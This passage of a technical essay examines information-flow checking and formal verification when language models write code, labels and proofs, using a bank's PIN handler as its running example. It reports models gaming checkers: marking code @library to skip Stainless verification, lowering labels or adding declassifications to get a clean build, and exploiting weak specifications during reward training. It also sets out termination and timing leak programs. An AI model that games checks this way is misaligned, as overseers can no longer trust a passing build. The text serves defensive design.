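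Prompting also leaves the policy to the model. The compiler enforces the `Filename` rule only because the model wrote it. If the model left the rule out, by mistake or because an attacker had hijacked the model, the program would still compile. With TACIT or ELBA, the rule is in a library that the model can't change.

Sternfeld and colleagues also asked models to write programs for Stainless, a tool that proves properties of Scala code. No model could do this reliably. One factorial program compiled, but only because the model had marked its main functions `@library`, which makes Stainless skip verifying them.

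## When the model can write its own exceptions

Stainless accepted the factorial program because nothing stopped the model from writing the instruction that switches verification off. An information-flow checker has the same weakness if the author of the code can also write labels and declassifications. An agent that gets a flow error can change the program so that the secret no longer reaches the sink, lower the label so that the data no longer counts as secret, or add a declassification. All three remove the error, but only the first stops the leak.

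### Three repairs of one PIN handler

Here is the bank's handler with the careless log line and its labels at the top:

```
pin: secret;  guess, tries, log, reply: public

1  log := pin
2  reply := declassify(guess = pin)
```

Line 2 is the release that every login needs. The checker rejects line 1.

| Repair | Edit | What the log receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flow | Line 1 becomes `log := tries` | The number of attempts |
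| Lower the label | The declaration becomes `pin: public` | The PIN |
| Add a declassification | Line 1 becomes `log := declassify(pin)` | The PIN |

All three versions compile and give the customer the same reply, so a unit test of the reply passes whichever repair the model makes.

The compiler can't distinguish the repairs because it checks a program against its labels and exceptions, and two of the repairs change those. Delimited release, for example, compares pairs of runs that start with the same public data and agree on every declassified expression. For any one guess, 9,999 of the 10,000 PINs give the answer "no", and the handler with the fixed log line must treat every pair of them alike, nearly 50 million pairs in all. If the program declassifies `pin` itself, the definition compares only runs with the same PIN. Lowering the label has the same effect because it makes the PIN part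 of the public data that both runs share. Both programs satisfy the definition even though it no longer protects the PIN.

Adding a declassification to a secure program can't make it insecure, because each declassification weakens what "secure" means for that program. Sabelfeld and Sands call this general principle *monotonicity of release*.

Lowering the PIN's label is the more damaging of the two bad repairs because it removes protection from the PIN everywhere in the program, including in code added later, and a search for `declassify` won't find the change. The declassification releases the PIN on only one line, which that search will find.

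Fixing the flow usually takes the most work. The PIN may be in the log for a reason, perhaps to help support staff see why logins fail, and a proper repair has to give them something harmless instead. Askarov and Sabelfeld reported the effort for a whole program, a poker game. The Java version took about 60 hours and the first Jif version took 150, not counting the time to learn Jif. During the conversion, they either repaired each flow that the compiler found or declared it openly. A model told to get a clean build could skip much of that work by changing a few labels.

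### What people used declassification for

Honest programmers need exceptions too, so a checker can't forbid them all. In the poker game's main class, 11 of the 14 declassifications are essential. Eight let the protocol send its messages, and three let the players check each other for cheating afterwards. The eight are safe only if the cryptography is sound, which Jif can't verify.

Two of the others only suppressed the checker's errors, because the values had always been public. The last reports whether drawing a card succeeded, which reveals a fact about secret data but much less than a Java exception would.

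The SIF web applications needed more releases for about the same amount of code:

| | Poker game | SIF mail system, calendar and user library |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 4,500 | 4,029 |
| Releases | 14, in the main class | 39, including endorsements |
| Essential to what the program does | 11 | 12 |
| Due to how the programmers stored or labelled data | 2 | 26 |
| Other | 1 report of success or failure | 1 limit of the compiler |

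The 26 are a grey area, because they follow from strict labels that the SIF programmers chose for the extra protection.

By this count, people rarely declassified data just to make their code compile. But these programs were written by researchers who wanted to find out what the language could do, so they had good reason to be careful.

A low count can also mislead. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe how to avoid declassifying public keys by writing the library's declaration so that the public half of a key pair comes out with a public label. They point out that the flow is still there, but Jif can no longer detect it. This declaration is correct, but a wrong one would hide a leak in the same way.

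The poker game needed a run-time flag to control the timing of its last three releases. In *End-to-End Enforcement of Erasure and Declassification*, Chong and Myers (2008) extended Jif with policies for when a program may release data and when it must delete the data, and proved that well-typed programs obey them. The voting system Civitas uses such policies. Its counting authorities shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter, and each authority commits in advance to random bits that later let others check the shuffle. The label on those bits lets only that authority read them until every authority has committed, after which the program may release them to everyone.

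A deletion policy covers voters' credentials. Each registration authority holds a share of a voter's credential, and code inserted by the compiler wipes the share from memory once the voter has received it. The authority then can't leak the share later, but it also can't reissue it to a voter who loses it.

These policies still rely on trusted code. The programmers choose the line at which "everyone has committed" becomes true. Civitas has more than 13,000 lines in the extended Jif and about 8,000 lines of plain Java for input, output and encryption. Over a third of the system, including the code that sends data out, is therefore outside the checker.

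### What models do with other checkers

Some current tools deliberately let a model suppress a checker's errors. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't remove a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts a comment that suppresses the error. It marks suspected bugs for a person to review, and adds a neutral explanation where the code is valid but the type system can't describe it. After every edit, a separate step translates the code to plain JavaScript and alerts the agent if the result differs from the original.

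That safeguard suits the job but would be wrong for leaks. The comparison would raise an alert if the model took the PIN out of the log, since that changes what the program does, but it would pass a lowered label or an added `declassify`, which leave the program running exactly as before.

*CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents a system in which one agent decides whether a warning about Java code is genuine, and a second agent fixes genuine warnings and suppresses the rest. When the second agent is trying to fix a warning and has five or fewer steps left, the system adds a message strongly urging it to produce a fix. Some suppressions turn off a rule for a whole method or class, so they would also hide later mistakes there.

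This arrangement would depend heavily on the agent that sorts the information-flow alarms. An agent that recognised 90% of the 162 true alarms in King and colleagues' study would suppress about 16 of them.

Neither system involves secrecy labels, so neither shows how often a model would declassify a secret to get a clean build. The existing indirect evidence shows that models can suppress errors, but it doesn't measure how often they do so wrongly. A direct test would give models programs with known leaks, ask for a clean build, and count how often they chose each repair.

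Proof tools offer similar choices. If a program fails verification, its author can correct the program, weaken the specification (the statement to prove), or tell the tool to assume the missing fact. The mark that got the factorial program past Stainless worked much like an assumption. A tool can prove anything from a false assumption, so "verified" means little if the model may add assumptions. A fair benchmark must therefore fix the specification in advance and reject any proof that contains unapproved assumptions.

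### Taking the choices away from the model

An *escape hatch* is any language feature that lets code bypass the checker, such as a declassification, an unchecked cast or an assumed fact. A bank can restrict escape hatches in several ways, which don't all stop the same repairs.

| Control | Lowered label | Needless `declassify` | Unchecked cast or unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and policy in files the model can't edit | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
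| Authority required to declassify | No effect | Stops it outside authorised code | No effect |
| Language subset without escape hatches | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Reviewed release functions instead of `declassify` | No effect | Limits each release to a fixed form | No effect |
| Human review of every changed exception | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

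Locking the labels probably takes the least work of these. The labels on the PIN, the log and the reply go into files that the model can read but not edit, along with the declarations for library functions and the build settings that determine which code the compiler checks. The compiler infers the labels of most local variables, so the model can still write ordinary code without human approval.

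Work is delayed when a program needs new data, because somebody has to label it. If a model adds a field for customers' security questions, the checker should treat the field as secret until somebody labels it. This will cause some false alarms, but if new fields were public by default, a model could avoid the labels by storing secrets in a new field.

Jif also lets code declassify data only with the owner's authority, and Askarov and Sabelfeld gave a player's authority to just two functions, one that returns the public key and one that runs the game. They warn that programmers can easily misuse the clause that grants it. Suppose the bank has a function that releases a PIN so that another program can print it in a letter to the customer. There are two ways to declare it:

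```
int releasePin() where authority(bank)
int releasePin() where caller(bank)
```

A reviewer has to notice the one-word difference between `authority` and `caller`. With `authority`, the function has the bank's authority whoever calls it, so the model's code could call it and get the PIN. With `caller`, the calling code must already have the bank's authority, so the compiler rejects a call from the model's code.

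Requiring authority means people must write the authorised code, or at least check it closely, and keep it separate from the rest. It also doesn't limit what that code releases, so a mistake inside an authorised function can still expose any secret the function can read.

A restricted language closes the remaining routes around the checker. In TACIT, where agents write Scala programs, safe mode does this. TACIT's design includes a method for unwrapping classified data, but calling it requires a capability that the agent's code can't create, though a person with clearance may hold it.

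Such a restriction also rules out some harmless code. Odersky and colleagues mention a function that stores its earlier results in a table to avoid recomputing them. No outside code can observe the table, but changing it breaks the rules. A library author can mark the module as safe, and must then make sure it is. If the model could add that mark itself, the restriction would achieve very little.

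A model that can't declassify has to find a real repair, and some are easy. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe a program that reads input, updates secret data and then reads more input. Jif rejects the second read because the update might raise an exception that depends on the secret. Moving both reads before the update solves the problem without declassification, as long as the second input doesn't depend on the update.

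Other tasks do need an exception. Garby and colleagues' banking agent completed fewer tasks when it could no longer write its own endorsements. Their result concerns trust rather than secrecy, but it suggests that a total ban on model-written exceptions would leave noticeably more tasks unfinished.

### Release functions and the mistakes in them

The model's code can still be useful if it can call a short list of functions that people have reviewed, like the approved declassifiers in JPmail. The bank's list might start with `pinMatches(customer, guess)`, which returns a public yes or no. The model can't change the comparison inside this function from `=` to `<`.

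Reviewers can then concentrate on a small amount of code, but a mistake there affects every program that uses it. Suppose the bank adds `lastFour(text)`, which releases the last four characters of a secret so that receipts can show the end of a card number. If a program passes it a four-digit PIN, the function releases the whole PIN. The function should accept only card numbers, and the type system can enforce that if someone thinks to add the restriction.

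`pinMatches` also has to limit the number of guesses itself, because the model's code could otherwise call it any number of times. The count has to be stored with the customer's account, where the scripts can't reset it. If the count restarted with each script, an agent allowed three guesses per script could be sure of any PIN after 3,333 scripts.

Encryption needs similar care. Askarov and Sabelfeld considered functions that would encrypt a secret and release the result to callers with no authority. They judged this safe but didn't need it for the poker game. It is safe only if the caller can't choose the key. Otherwise, hijacked code could supply a key that the attacker knows, and the attacker could decrypt the secret.

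The types in TACIT ensure that the separate model behind `chat` gets no capabilities through the call, but they can't ensure that the service running it forgets each request. If the service kept one customer's record as context for a question about another, the compiler couldn't detect the leak, because it would happen outside the code. Odersky and colleagues leave this guarantee to the people who build and run the system.

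Even a well-designed function can release the wrong data if hostile code changes its input. Delimited release and robust declassification address this laundering problem. The list also needs maintenance, because each new kind of release requires another function. A busy team may be tempted to add a general `release(value)`, which does the same thing as `declassify`.

### Reviewing every changed exception

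Somebody has to approve the labels, the release functions and any remaining declassifications. A build system can list every exception that a change adds or alters, and block the change until a named person approves each one. Askarov and Sabelfeld's record of their 14 declassifications would make a good form for this. For each one, they noted what it releases, who may release it, where in the program, and when. For example, a player may release their own secret key during verification, after the game has ended. A model could fill in the form for `log := declassify(pin)`, but a reviewer would find it hard to overlook the entry "the PIN, at every login".

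Fourteen entries are few enough to read carefully. But at the rate found in the SIF applications, 10,000 lines of new code would contain about 97 releases, spread over nearly 450 instructions.

The evidence on how people review agents' code is not very reassuring. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that coding agents had written and project maintainers had accepted. Only 1,501 of them (22%) had review comments. After the researchers removed comments that were from bots or not in English, 2,735 of the 9,403 comments remained. A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, so the pull requests without comments weren't necessarily ignored.

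*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of those made by people. But they rejected requests mainly for reasons such as the size of the change or a preference for another solution, rather than flaws in the code. A needless declassification is a one-word edit, so maintainers would be unlikely to reject it for those reasons.

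Another model could review the exceptions, but somebody still has to act on its comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 review comments by three coding agents, cites earlier research in which about 60% to 70% of language models' comments remained unresolved. If the reviewing model flags an exception, the build should therefore stop until a person resolves the issue.

The more often the build stops, the less attention each request is likely to get, a problem that Odersky and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Approving steps separately can also miss a leak, because an agent may have permission to read a secret in one step and to send a message in a later one.

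Reducing the number of requests probably helps more than improving the form. With locked labels and a good set of release functions, most changes to the bank's permanent software would contain no new exceptions, and one careful person could examine the rest. Short scripts leave no time for review, so they should use only release functions that people have already approved. If a script needs a new one, the task has to wait for approval.

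## Language models as writers of labels and proofs

Some of the exceptions that reviewers have to approve exist only because the typing rules reject harmless code. One example is the program that sets a public greeting to 1 in both branches of a test on the PIN. A programmer could declassify the greeting, but the reviewer would then have one more exception to read. A proof that the greeting doesn't depend on the PIN would make the exception unnecessary. Until recently, such proofs took far too much work for ordinary software. For example, the original verification of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years, and its proofs now fill roughly 200,000 lines (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). Language models have greatly reduced the work needed, though most of the evidence concerns proofs about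 single runs of a program.

### Checking two runs at once

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove automatically that each method meets the conditions written beside it. It checks one run at a time, so a proof of noninterference needs self-composition, with both copies of the program in one method:

```dafny
method TwoRuns(pin1: int, pin2: int, start1: int, start2: int)
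  requires start1 == start2        // public inputs agree
{
  var greeting1 := start1;
  var greeting2 := start2;
  if pin1 == 1234 { greeting1 := 1; } else { greeting1 := 1; }
  if pin2 == 1234 { greeting2 := 1; } else { greeting2 := 1; }
  assert greeting1 == greeting2;   // public outputs agree
}
```

Dafny assumes the `requires` line and has to prove the `assert` line. Nothing restricts `pin1` and `pin2`, so the proof covers every pair of PINs. The two copies can take four combinations of branches, and both greetings end up as 1 in all of them. The proof succeeds where typing fails because the verifier takes the assigned values into account.

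The handler with the friendly hint fails this test because the two copies can set `too_low` to different values. But a failed proof doesn't always mean a leak, because the verifier may only need more help from the author.

The yes-or-no answer that a login needs would fail too, unless the author adds an assumption:

```dafny
  requires (guess == pin1) == (guess == pin2)
```

This restricts the proof to pairs of PINs that give the same login answer, as delimited release does. The answer now passes but the hint still fails, because a guess of 5000 is wrong for both 4000 and 7000 but gives a different hint for each. If a model wrote `requires pin1 == pin2` instead, every deterministic program would pass, including one that logs the PIN.

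The author also has to account for every output. An assertion about final values misses a PIN that the program logs and then overwrites, so the author has to represent the log as a list that only grows and compare the whole lists.

Loops take the most work. The verifier needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every iteration. Suppose a loop adds up a public fee while also updating a secret balance. If the second copy starts after the first has finished, the invariant must specify exactly what fee the loop computes, or the verifier can't compare the results. If the copies alternate, one iteration each, the invariant can be just `fee1 == fee2` and equality of the loop counters. A language model might take over the work of choosing a good arrangement and a good invariant.

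Dafny also requires a proof that every loop ends, unless the author turns this requirement off. With it on, a verified program can't reveal the PIN by running forever.

### Proofs of statements that people supplied

Verus verifies Rust code in roughly the way Dafny verifies code written in its own language. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, where the author builds a proof in steps and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. With all of these tools, it matters a great deal whether the model only has to prove a given statement or must also write it.

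In August 2025, proving a given statement was still hard for models. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and a smaller model on two established Rocq projects. One was Verdi, a framework for distributed systems, where GPT-3.5 had failed to prove 520 of 579 theorems in earlier research. The newer models did much better on short proofs than on long ones, and showing them the relevant definitions helped a lot. Some of their proofs were clever, while others repeated one step seemingly without end.

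A month later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported results for nine models on thousands of tasks that required generating code together with a proof that it is correct. The best model on each set of tasks did well in Dafny but badly in Verus and Lean.

Less than a year after that, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a large Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. They had removed the existing proofs and asked the agent to write new ones. When the kernel rejected a proof, the agent got back the error and the unfinished goal, and it could retry up to 30 times. It proved 79.2% of the lemmas on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 retries. The work took about 16 days of computing.

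*KVerus* (2026) describes a more specialised system for Rust projects, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for seL4.

| Study | Tasks, with the statement given | Tool | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 782 programs to verify | Dafny | 89.2% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 157 programs to write and verify | Dafny | 76.4% |
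| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 157 programs to write and verify | Verus | 30.7% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 4,006 programs to write and verify | Lean | 38.0% |
| He and colleagues | Theorems about seL4 | Isabelle | 77.6% |
| *KVerus* | Proofs in whole Rust projects | Verus | 51.0% |
| Kan and colleagues | 4,257 lemmas in Iris | Rocq | 100% |
| Kan and colleagues | 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries | Rocq | 100% |
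| Kan and colleagues | 318 lemmas about regular languages | Rocq | 100% |
| Kan and colleagues | 72 lemmas with no earlier Lean proof | Lean | 100% |

The perfect scores need qualification because the original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues respond that, apart from trivial one-line cases, the new proofs differ from the old ones. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence, although the same mathematics already had proofs in Rocq. A larger limitation is that experts had already chosen every lemma. Much of the work in a new proof is finding intermediate steps of the right size, and the size of the steps affected the agent's success. The Lean version divides the material covered by 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones, and the agent proved 90.3% of these on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas.

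Smaller and open models are catching up on easy proofs. Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a file of short proofs, but it often failed on lemmas whose proofs were longer than about fifty lines. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. *RAIN* (2026) reports an average cost per Rocq theorem of about 3 cents with Claude Code and a cheap DeepSeek model, and about 62 cents with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4.

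Whole projects are harder to verify, although the system behind *KVerus* verified 23 functions in a memory manager that nobody had verified before. Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports weak early results on a real cryptography library in Lean. According to *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), earlier research on models and Verus dealt only with proof hints for existing specifications.

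A kernel will reject a wrong proof written by a model. The model could still assume the missing fact or change the statement, so Kan and colleagues had their software reject unfinished proofs, new axioms and altered lemmas. With those checks in place, people need to read only the statement, not the proof.

### When the model also writes the specification

CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean, tests the whole process on 161 small problems. The model reads a description in plain English, writes a specification, and proves that this specification is equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original tests, no system completed every step on more than one problem.

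In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 59 problems. They also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. When the agent could instead write its own specification, provided it was a reasonable reading of the description, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems. The agents themselves judged what was reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

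In 21 cases the reference misinterpreted the description. Another common error, found in 15 references, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". A bank's specification with this error might require that "the guess equals the PIN and the reply is yes", which no program can satisfy when the guess is wrong. Trying to prove a program correct exposes an error like that immediately, but Claude still completed proofs against 34 of the flawed references, more often where the flaw made the specification weaker. A completed proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right.

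Training can make this worse by rewarding a model for finding weak specifications. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models retry, the success rate rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), an agent using a much stronger model solved 10 of 12 competition problems, but it also exploited a loophole in the formal statement of one of them before later producing a proper proof.

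People don't write specifications reliably either. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study of six verified Dafny systems that found ten specification bugs, each of which let an incorrect program pass. Some errors may remain even after careful work. *AxDafny* (2026) describes 250 specifications drafted with a model's help and reviewed by hand. A model used as an additional reviewer flagged 14 as not matching the original problem, and the researchers revised them.

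*DafnyCert* mechanically tests whether a specification is strong, meaning that Dafny can prove it permits only one output for each input. A specification is weak if two programs can satisfy it and give different outputs for the same input. The test resembles self-composition, but it compares runs with the same secrets, so it can't replace a check for leaks. For example, the specification "the log equals the PIN" is strong because it permits exactly one output, even though that output leaks the PIN.

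*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) tests whether a specification matches what its author meant. One model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In the bank example, the translation might read "the reply is the same for any two PINs, provided that the PINs are equal". A reader should notice that this guarantees nothing about different PINs.

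Noninterference is easier to specify correctly than functional behavior, because its specification is short and has the same form for every program. The author lists the public inputs, the public outputs and the permitted releases. A functional specification has to describe what the program computes, which leaves many more chances for error.

### How far these results carry over to noninterference

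An ordinary proof about single runs is sometimes enough to establish noninterference. Suppose a model proves that the bank's handler always meets these conditions, where `old` means the value before the run:

```dafny
  ensures reply == (guess == pin)
  ensures tries == old(tries) + 1
  ensures log == old(log)
```

Every public output is now a formula of only public inputs and the one comparison that the bank agreed to release. Two runs with the same values for these must produce the same public outputs, so nobody has to write a two-run proof. But the list has to include every public output. If the handler is allowed to change the log and the author forgets the last line, a version that logs the PIN passes.

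Single-run proofs could also remove most of the false alarms that made Java checkers tiresome to use. In King and colleagues' study, 659 of the 725 false alarms came from null references and out-of-range array indexes that could not actually occur. To dismiss such an alarm, a model has to prove that the object exists or that the index is in range. These are standard tasks for tools like Verus and Dafny, and the checker could keep using its typing rules for everything else.

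Other programs need a proof that compares two runs. It is reasonable to require that a web page be the same for any two PINs, even though nobody wants to write a formula for every character on it. The closest test of models on statements like this uses seL4, for which people have already proved noninterference in Isabelle. Zhang and colleagues trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on theorems from ten parts of the project.

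| Part of seL4 | Proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | 101 of 233 | 43% |
| The nine other parts together | 240 of 427 | 56% |
| All ten | 341 of 660 | 52% |

Noninterference was harder than average for the model, but the theorems that connect the design to the C code were harder still, and it proved only 28% of them. The model had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and it received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. In practice, a prover would also have to find those.

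The theorems support one another, and the final guarantee fails if a single necessary lemma has no proof, so the 43% success rate doesn't measure how secure the kernel is. The model was also small, so its result is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Given Claude's results on Iris, I expect a strong agent to prove most of the 233 theorems with the same help.

No published study appears to test directly whether models can prove noninterference for ordinary application software, such as a login handler or a customer database. Such a test wouldn't be hard to set up. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists a conference management system and a social platform whose confidentiality researchers have verified in Isabelle. A researcher could delete those proofs and ask an agent to rebuild them, as Kan and colleagues did with Iris. A harder version would also delete the intermediate lemmas,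 and the hardest would give the agent only the program and a privacy policy in English.

### A solver that decides, and a model that decides

Researchers have tested language models on two-run proofs about hardware. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks circuit designs by self-composition. Two copies of the circuit get the same public inputs and different secrets, and an automatic solver tries to prove that an observer sees no difference between them. The solver often runs out of time because it has to find, without help, the facts that keep the two copies' behaviour matched.

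A person who understands the circuit can often supply those facts, and SLED-IFV asks Claude Opus 4.7 for them instead. The model can suggest two kinds of help:

- It can replace a complicated part of the circuit with a simple summary. The solver first proves that the real part obeys the summary, and then proves the property for anything that obeys it.
- It can name parts of the two copies that should always match, such as counters. The solver then has to prove those matches together with the original property.

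For Ibex, a small processor, the secret was a word in memory and the observer could see the pattern of memory accesses. The solver alone found no proof after 12 hours, but it finished in 56 seconds once the model had suggested which control signals should match.

SLED-IFV produced accepted proofs for all nine circuits in the test. Two had previously timed out, and the solver finished the other seven 3.7 to 603 times faster than before. These speed-ups don't include the model's own time, about 25 seconds per pass. In a separate test with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six of the nine first proposals led to a proof, and Sonnet corrected the other three using feedback from the failed checks.

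The model's suggestions can't make a leaky circuit pass, because the solver must prove each one. The model also writes some of the files that set up the proof, so a separate program checks that they don't change the property or add assumptions. This program and the solver are both part of the trusted base.

Each proof also has to fail on a copy of the circuit with a deliberate leak. The bank could run the same test by adding a line that logs the PIN. If the handler still passes, the specification is wrong. This would immediately expose the assumption `pin1 == pin2`.

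*LLM-IFT* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) relies on the language model itself to determine whether a circuit leaks sensitive data, with no proof that the answer is correct. The software divides the circuit into modules and orders them so that the model processes each one after the modules it depends on. The model describes how sensitive data moves through each module, then uses all of these descriptions to determine whether the circuit leaks.

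The researchers report results for eight leaky and eight safe designs:

| Model | Correct answers | Safe designs wrongly reported as leaky |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen Plus | 81.25% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.25% | 37.5% |

The models were much more accurate when the circuit was divided up. When they were given a whole design at once, none was right more than 69% of the time, and they reported at least five of the eight safe designs as leaky.

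A perfect score on 16 designs is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the next answer will be right. A method that was wrong about one design in six would still get all 16 right about 5% of the time. Qwen Plus's percentages also imply that it passed one leaky design as safe.

SLED-IFV failed on three of its nine first attempts with Sonnet, but its results are much more trustworthy than LLM-IFT's. A mistake by SLED-IFV's model wastes some solver time, while a mistake in LLM-IFT can let a leak through without warning. LLM-IFT could still be a good way to look for leaks in a design that nobody has specified, whereas SLED-IFV can't start until a person has said what is secret, what an observer sees and which conditions the proof may assume.

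### Labels that a model infers

Labelling sources and sinks in software specifies what is secret and who can see what, and models can suggest these labels too. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called IRIS infers lists of sources and sinks for taint tracking in ordinary code. A model can do work that would take a person days, such as reading the names and documentation of hundreds of library functions and recognising that one of them sends email.

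Xu and colleagues extend the idea to programs that themselves call a language model. If the bank's software puts a customer's record into a prompt, a standard taint tracker cannot determine how much of the record comes back in the reply. Their method, PRISM, uses models to classify what happens to each piece of inserted text into 25 categories, ranging from word-for-word copying to no trace. The tracker then follows the data only where some of its content reaches the reply.

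PRISM achieved an F1 score of 81.7%, where 100% is perfect and both missed flows and false alarms lower the score. The best alternative scored 62.8%, and treating every reply as tainted scored 47.5%. Different models and human experts mostly agreed on the categories.

This is a clear improvement for finding bugs, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy. Xu and colleagues describe their method as sound relative to its labels, meaning it misses nothing if the classification is right. Even a correct classification can overlook an implicit flow. Suppose a prompt contains a PIN and an instruction to refuse requests if the PIN starts with 7. A refusal then reveals the first digit without containing any of the PIN. Ruling this out requires treating the whole reply as secret, as LLMbda does, which brings back the false alarms.

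A wrong label doesn't disprove the noninterference theorem. The checker still enforces a policy correctly, but it's not the policy that the bank wanted. Whether anyone notices depends on the direction of the mistake:

| The model's mistake | Effect on the checker | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the stored PIN public | Accepts a program that logs the PIN | Probably nobody before the leak |
| Labels a log secret although outsiders can read it | Accepts the same program | Probably nobody before the leak |
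| Says that a library function has no side effects when it copies data | Accepts a leak through that function | Probably nobody before the leak |
| Labels the bank's opening hours secret | Rejects a harmless web page | The author, at once |

Authors correct the labels that cause errors and have no reason to look at the others, so over time the labels tend to become too permissive. Small error rates also add up. If a program has 40 secret sources and a model labels each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45%.

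The bank could therefore let a model label data from a source as more secret, or a sink as more public, without approval, because either change can only make the checker stricter. A person would have to approve changes in the other direction. This rule doesn't work for a variable that the program both reads and writes, such as the customer's guess, because labeling it secret would let the program copy the PIN into it.

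Models can also check labels that people have written. If the bank's staff label a log as private and a model classifies it as public, one of them is wrong, and someone should find out who can open the log.

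## Leaks that a passed check does not rule out

A program can have every label right, pass the check and still leak. The typing rules govern the values that a program sends to public sinks, but not how long it runs, whether it finishes, or what other software does with the data. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* points out that a program can leak through its running time by accident or on purpose, and predicts that attackers will use such routes more as checks close the direct ones.

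### Programs that hang or crash

The rules accept this program, in which `log` is a public variable that outsiders can watch:

```
1  n := 0
2  while n < 10000 do
3      log := n
4      if pin = n then
5          while 1 do skip
6      n := n + 1
```

Line 3 passes the check because the loop condition is public. Line 5 has a secret program-counter label, but it also passes because it assigns nothing. The program counts upwards and hangs when it reaches the PIN, so the last number in the log is the PIN.

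Askarov, Hunt and colleagues found in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that Jif, Flow Caml and the SPARK Examiner (a checker for a restricted form of the language Ada) all accept programs like this. Each new number in the log shows that the program hasn't hung yet, which rules out one more PIN. A run can therefore leak more than one bit, which researchers had often argued was the most a program could leak under a guarantee that ignores termination. That limit holds if the program produces output only at the end.

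The older definition of noninterference compares only runs that finish, so this program satisfies it simply by never finishing. Even a program that logs the PIN directly and then hangs would satisfy it. Askarov and colleagues replaced that definition with a stricter one, under which an observer may learn something from the fact that another public output appeared, but nothing from its value. They proved that the standard typing rules guarantee this.

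The proof also limits the damage. For given public inputs, a well-typed program has only one possible next output, so it can either produce that output or stop. After waiting for t outputs, an observer can distinguish at most t + 1 cases. If the secret has N bits and every value is equally likely, the chance of guessing it is at most

> (t + 1) / 2^N

In one run, a program can therefore do no better than count through the possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the time. Askarov and colleagues measured the speed on a 3 GHz processor. The first and last rows below are extrapolated from their rate.

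| Secret | Time to leak it in one run |
|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | About 14 microseconds, plus the wait to notice the hang |
| 32-bit number | Under 6 seconds |
| Card number with 15 significant digits | About 18.5 days |
| 128-bit encryption key | About 10²² years |

The last row is less reassuring for agents, because they can run many scripts. One script could hang if the first bit of a 128-bit key is 1, the next could test the second bit, and 128 scripts would reveal the whole key. Passwords that people choose are also easier to leak than random ones of the same length, because a program can try the common ones first.

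A program can leak a secret by crashing just as it can by hanging. In the Flow Caml version, Askarov and colleagues replaced the endless loop with a function that calls itself until the program runs out of stack space.

A hostile model could easily write the counting program, but a careless one is unlikely to. A careless model might write a handler that crashes on some unusual records, and such a crash typically reveals one fact about a record. Forbidding every loop whose condition depends on a secret would prevent the hang, but Askarov and colleagues call that restriction draconian.

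### A correct comparison that takes a variable time

The bank's digit-by-digit comparison stops at the first wrong digit, so an attacker who can time it needs at most 40 guesses to find the PIN, instead of 10,000. At three guesses a day, that takes two weeks instead of about nine years. The attacker may have to repeat each guess, because other activity on the machine makes the timings less precise.

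The usual defence against timing leaks is *constant-time code*, in which secrets must not affect which branch runs, which memory address the program uses, or any arithmetic whose duration varies (*DALC-CT*, 2026). Memory addresses matter because recently used data loads faster, and arithmetic matters because some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Early code for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, leaked secret keys through such divisions, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

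A comparison that follows the rule checks all four digits every time:

```python
different = 0
for i in range(4):
    different |= ord(guess[i]) ^ ord(pin[i])
return different == 0
```

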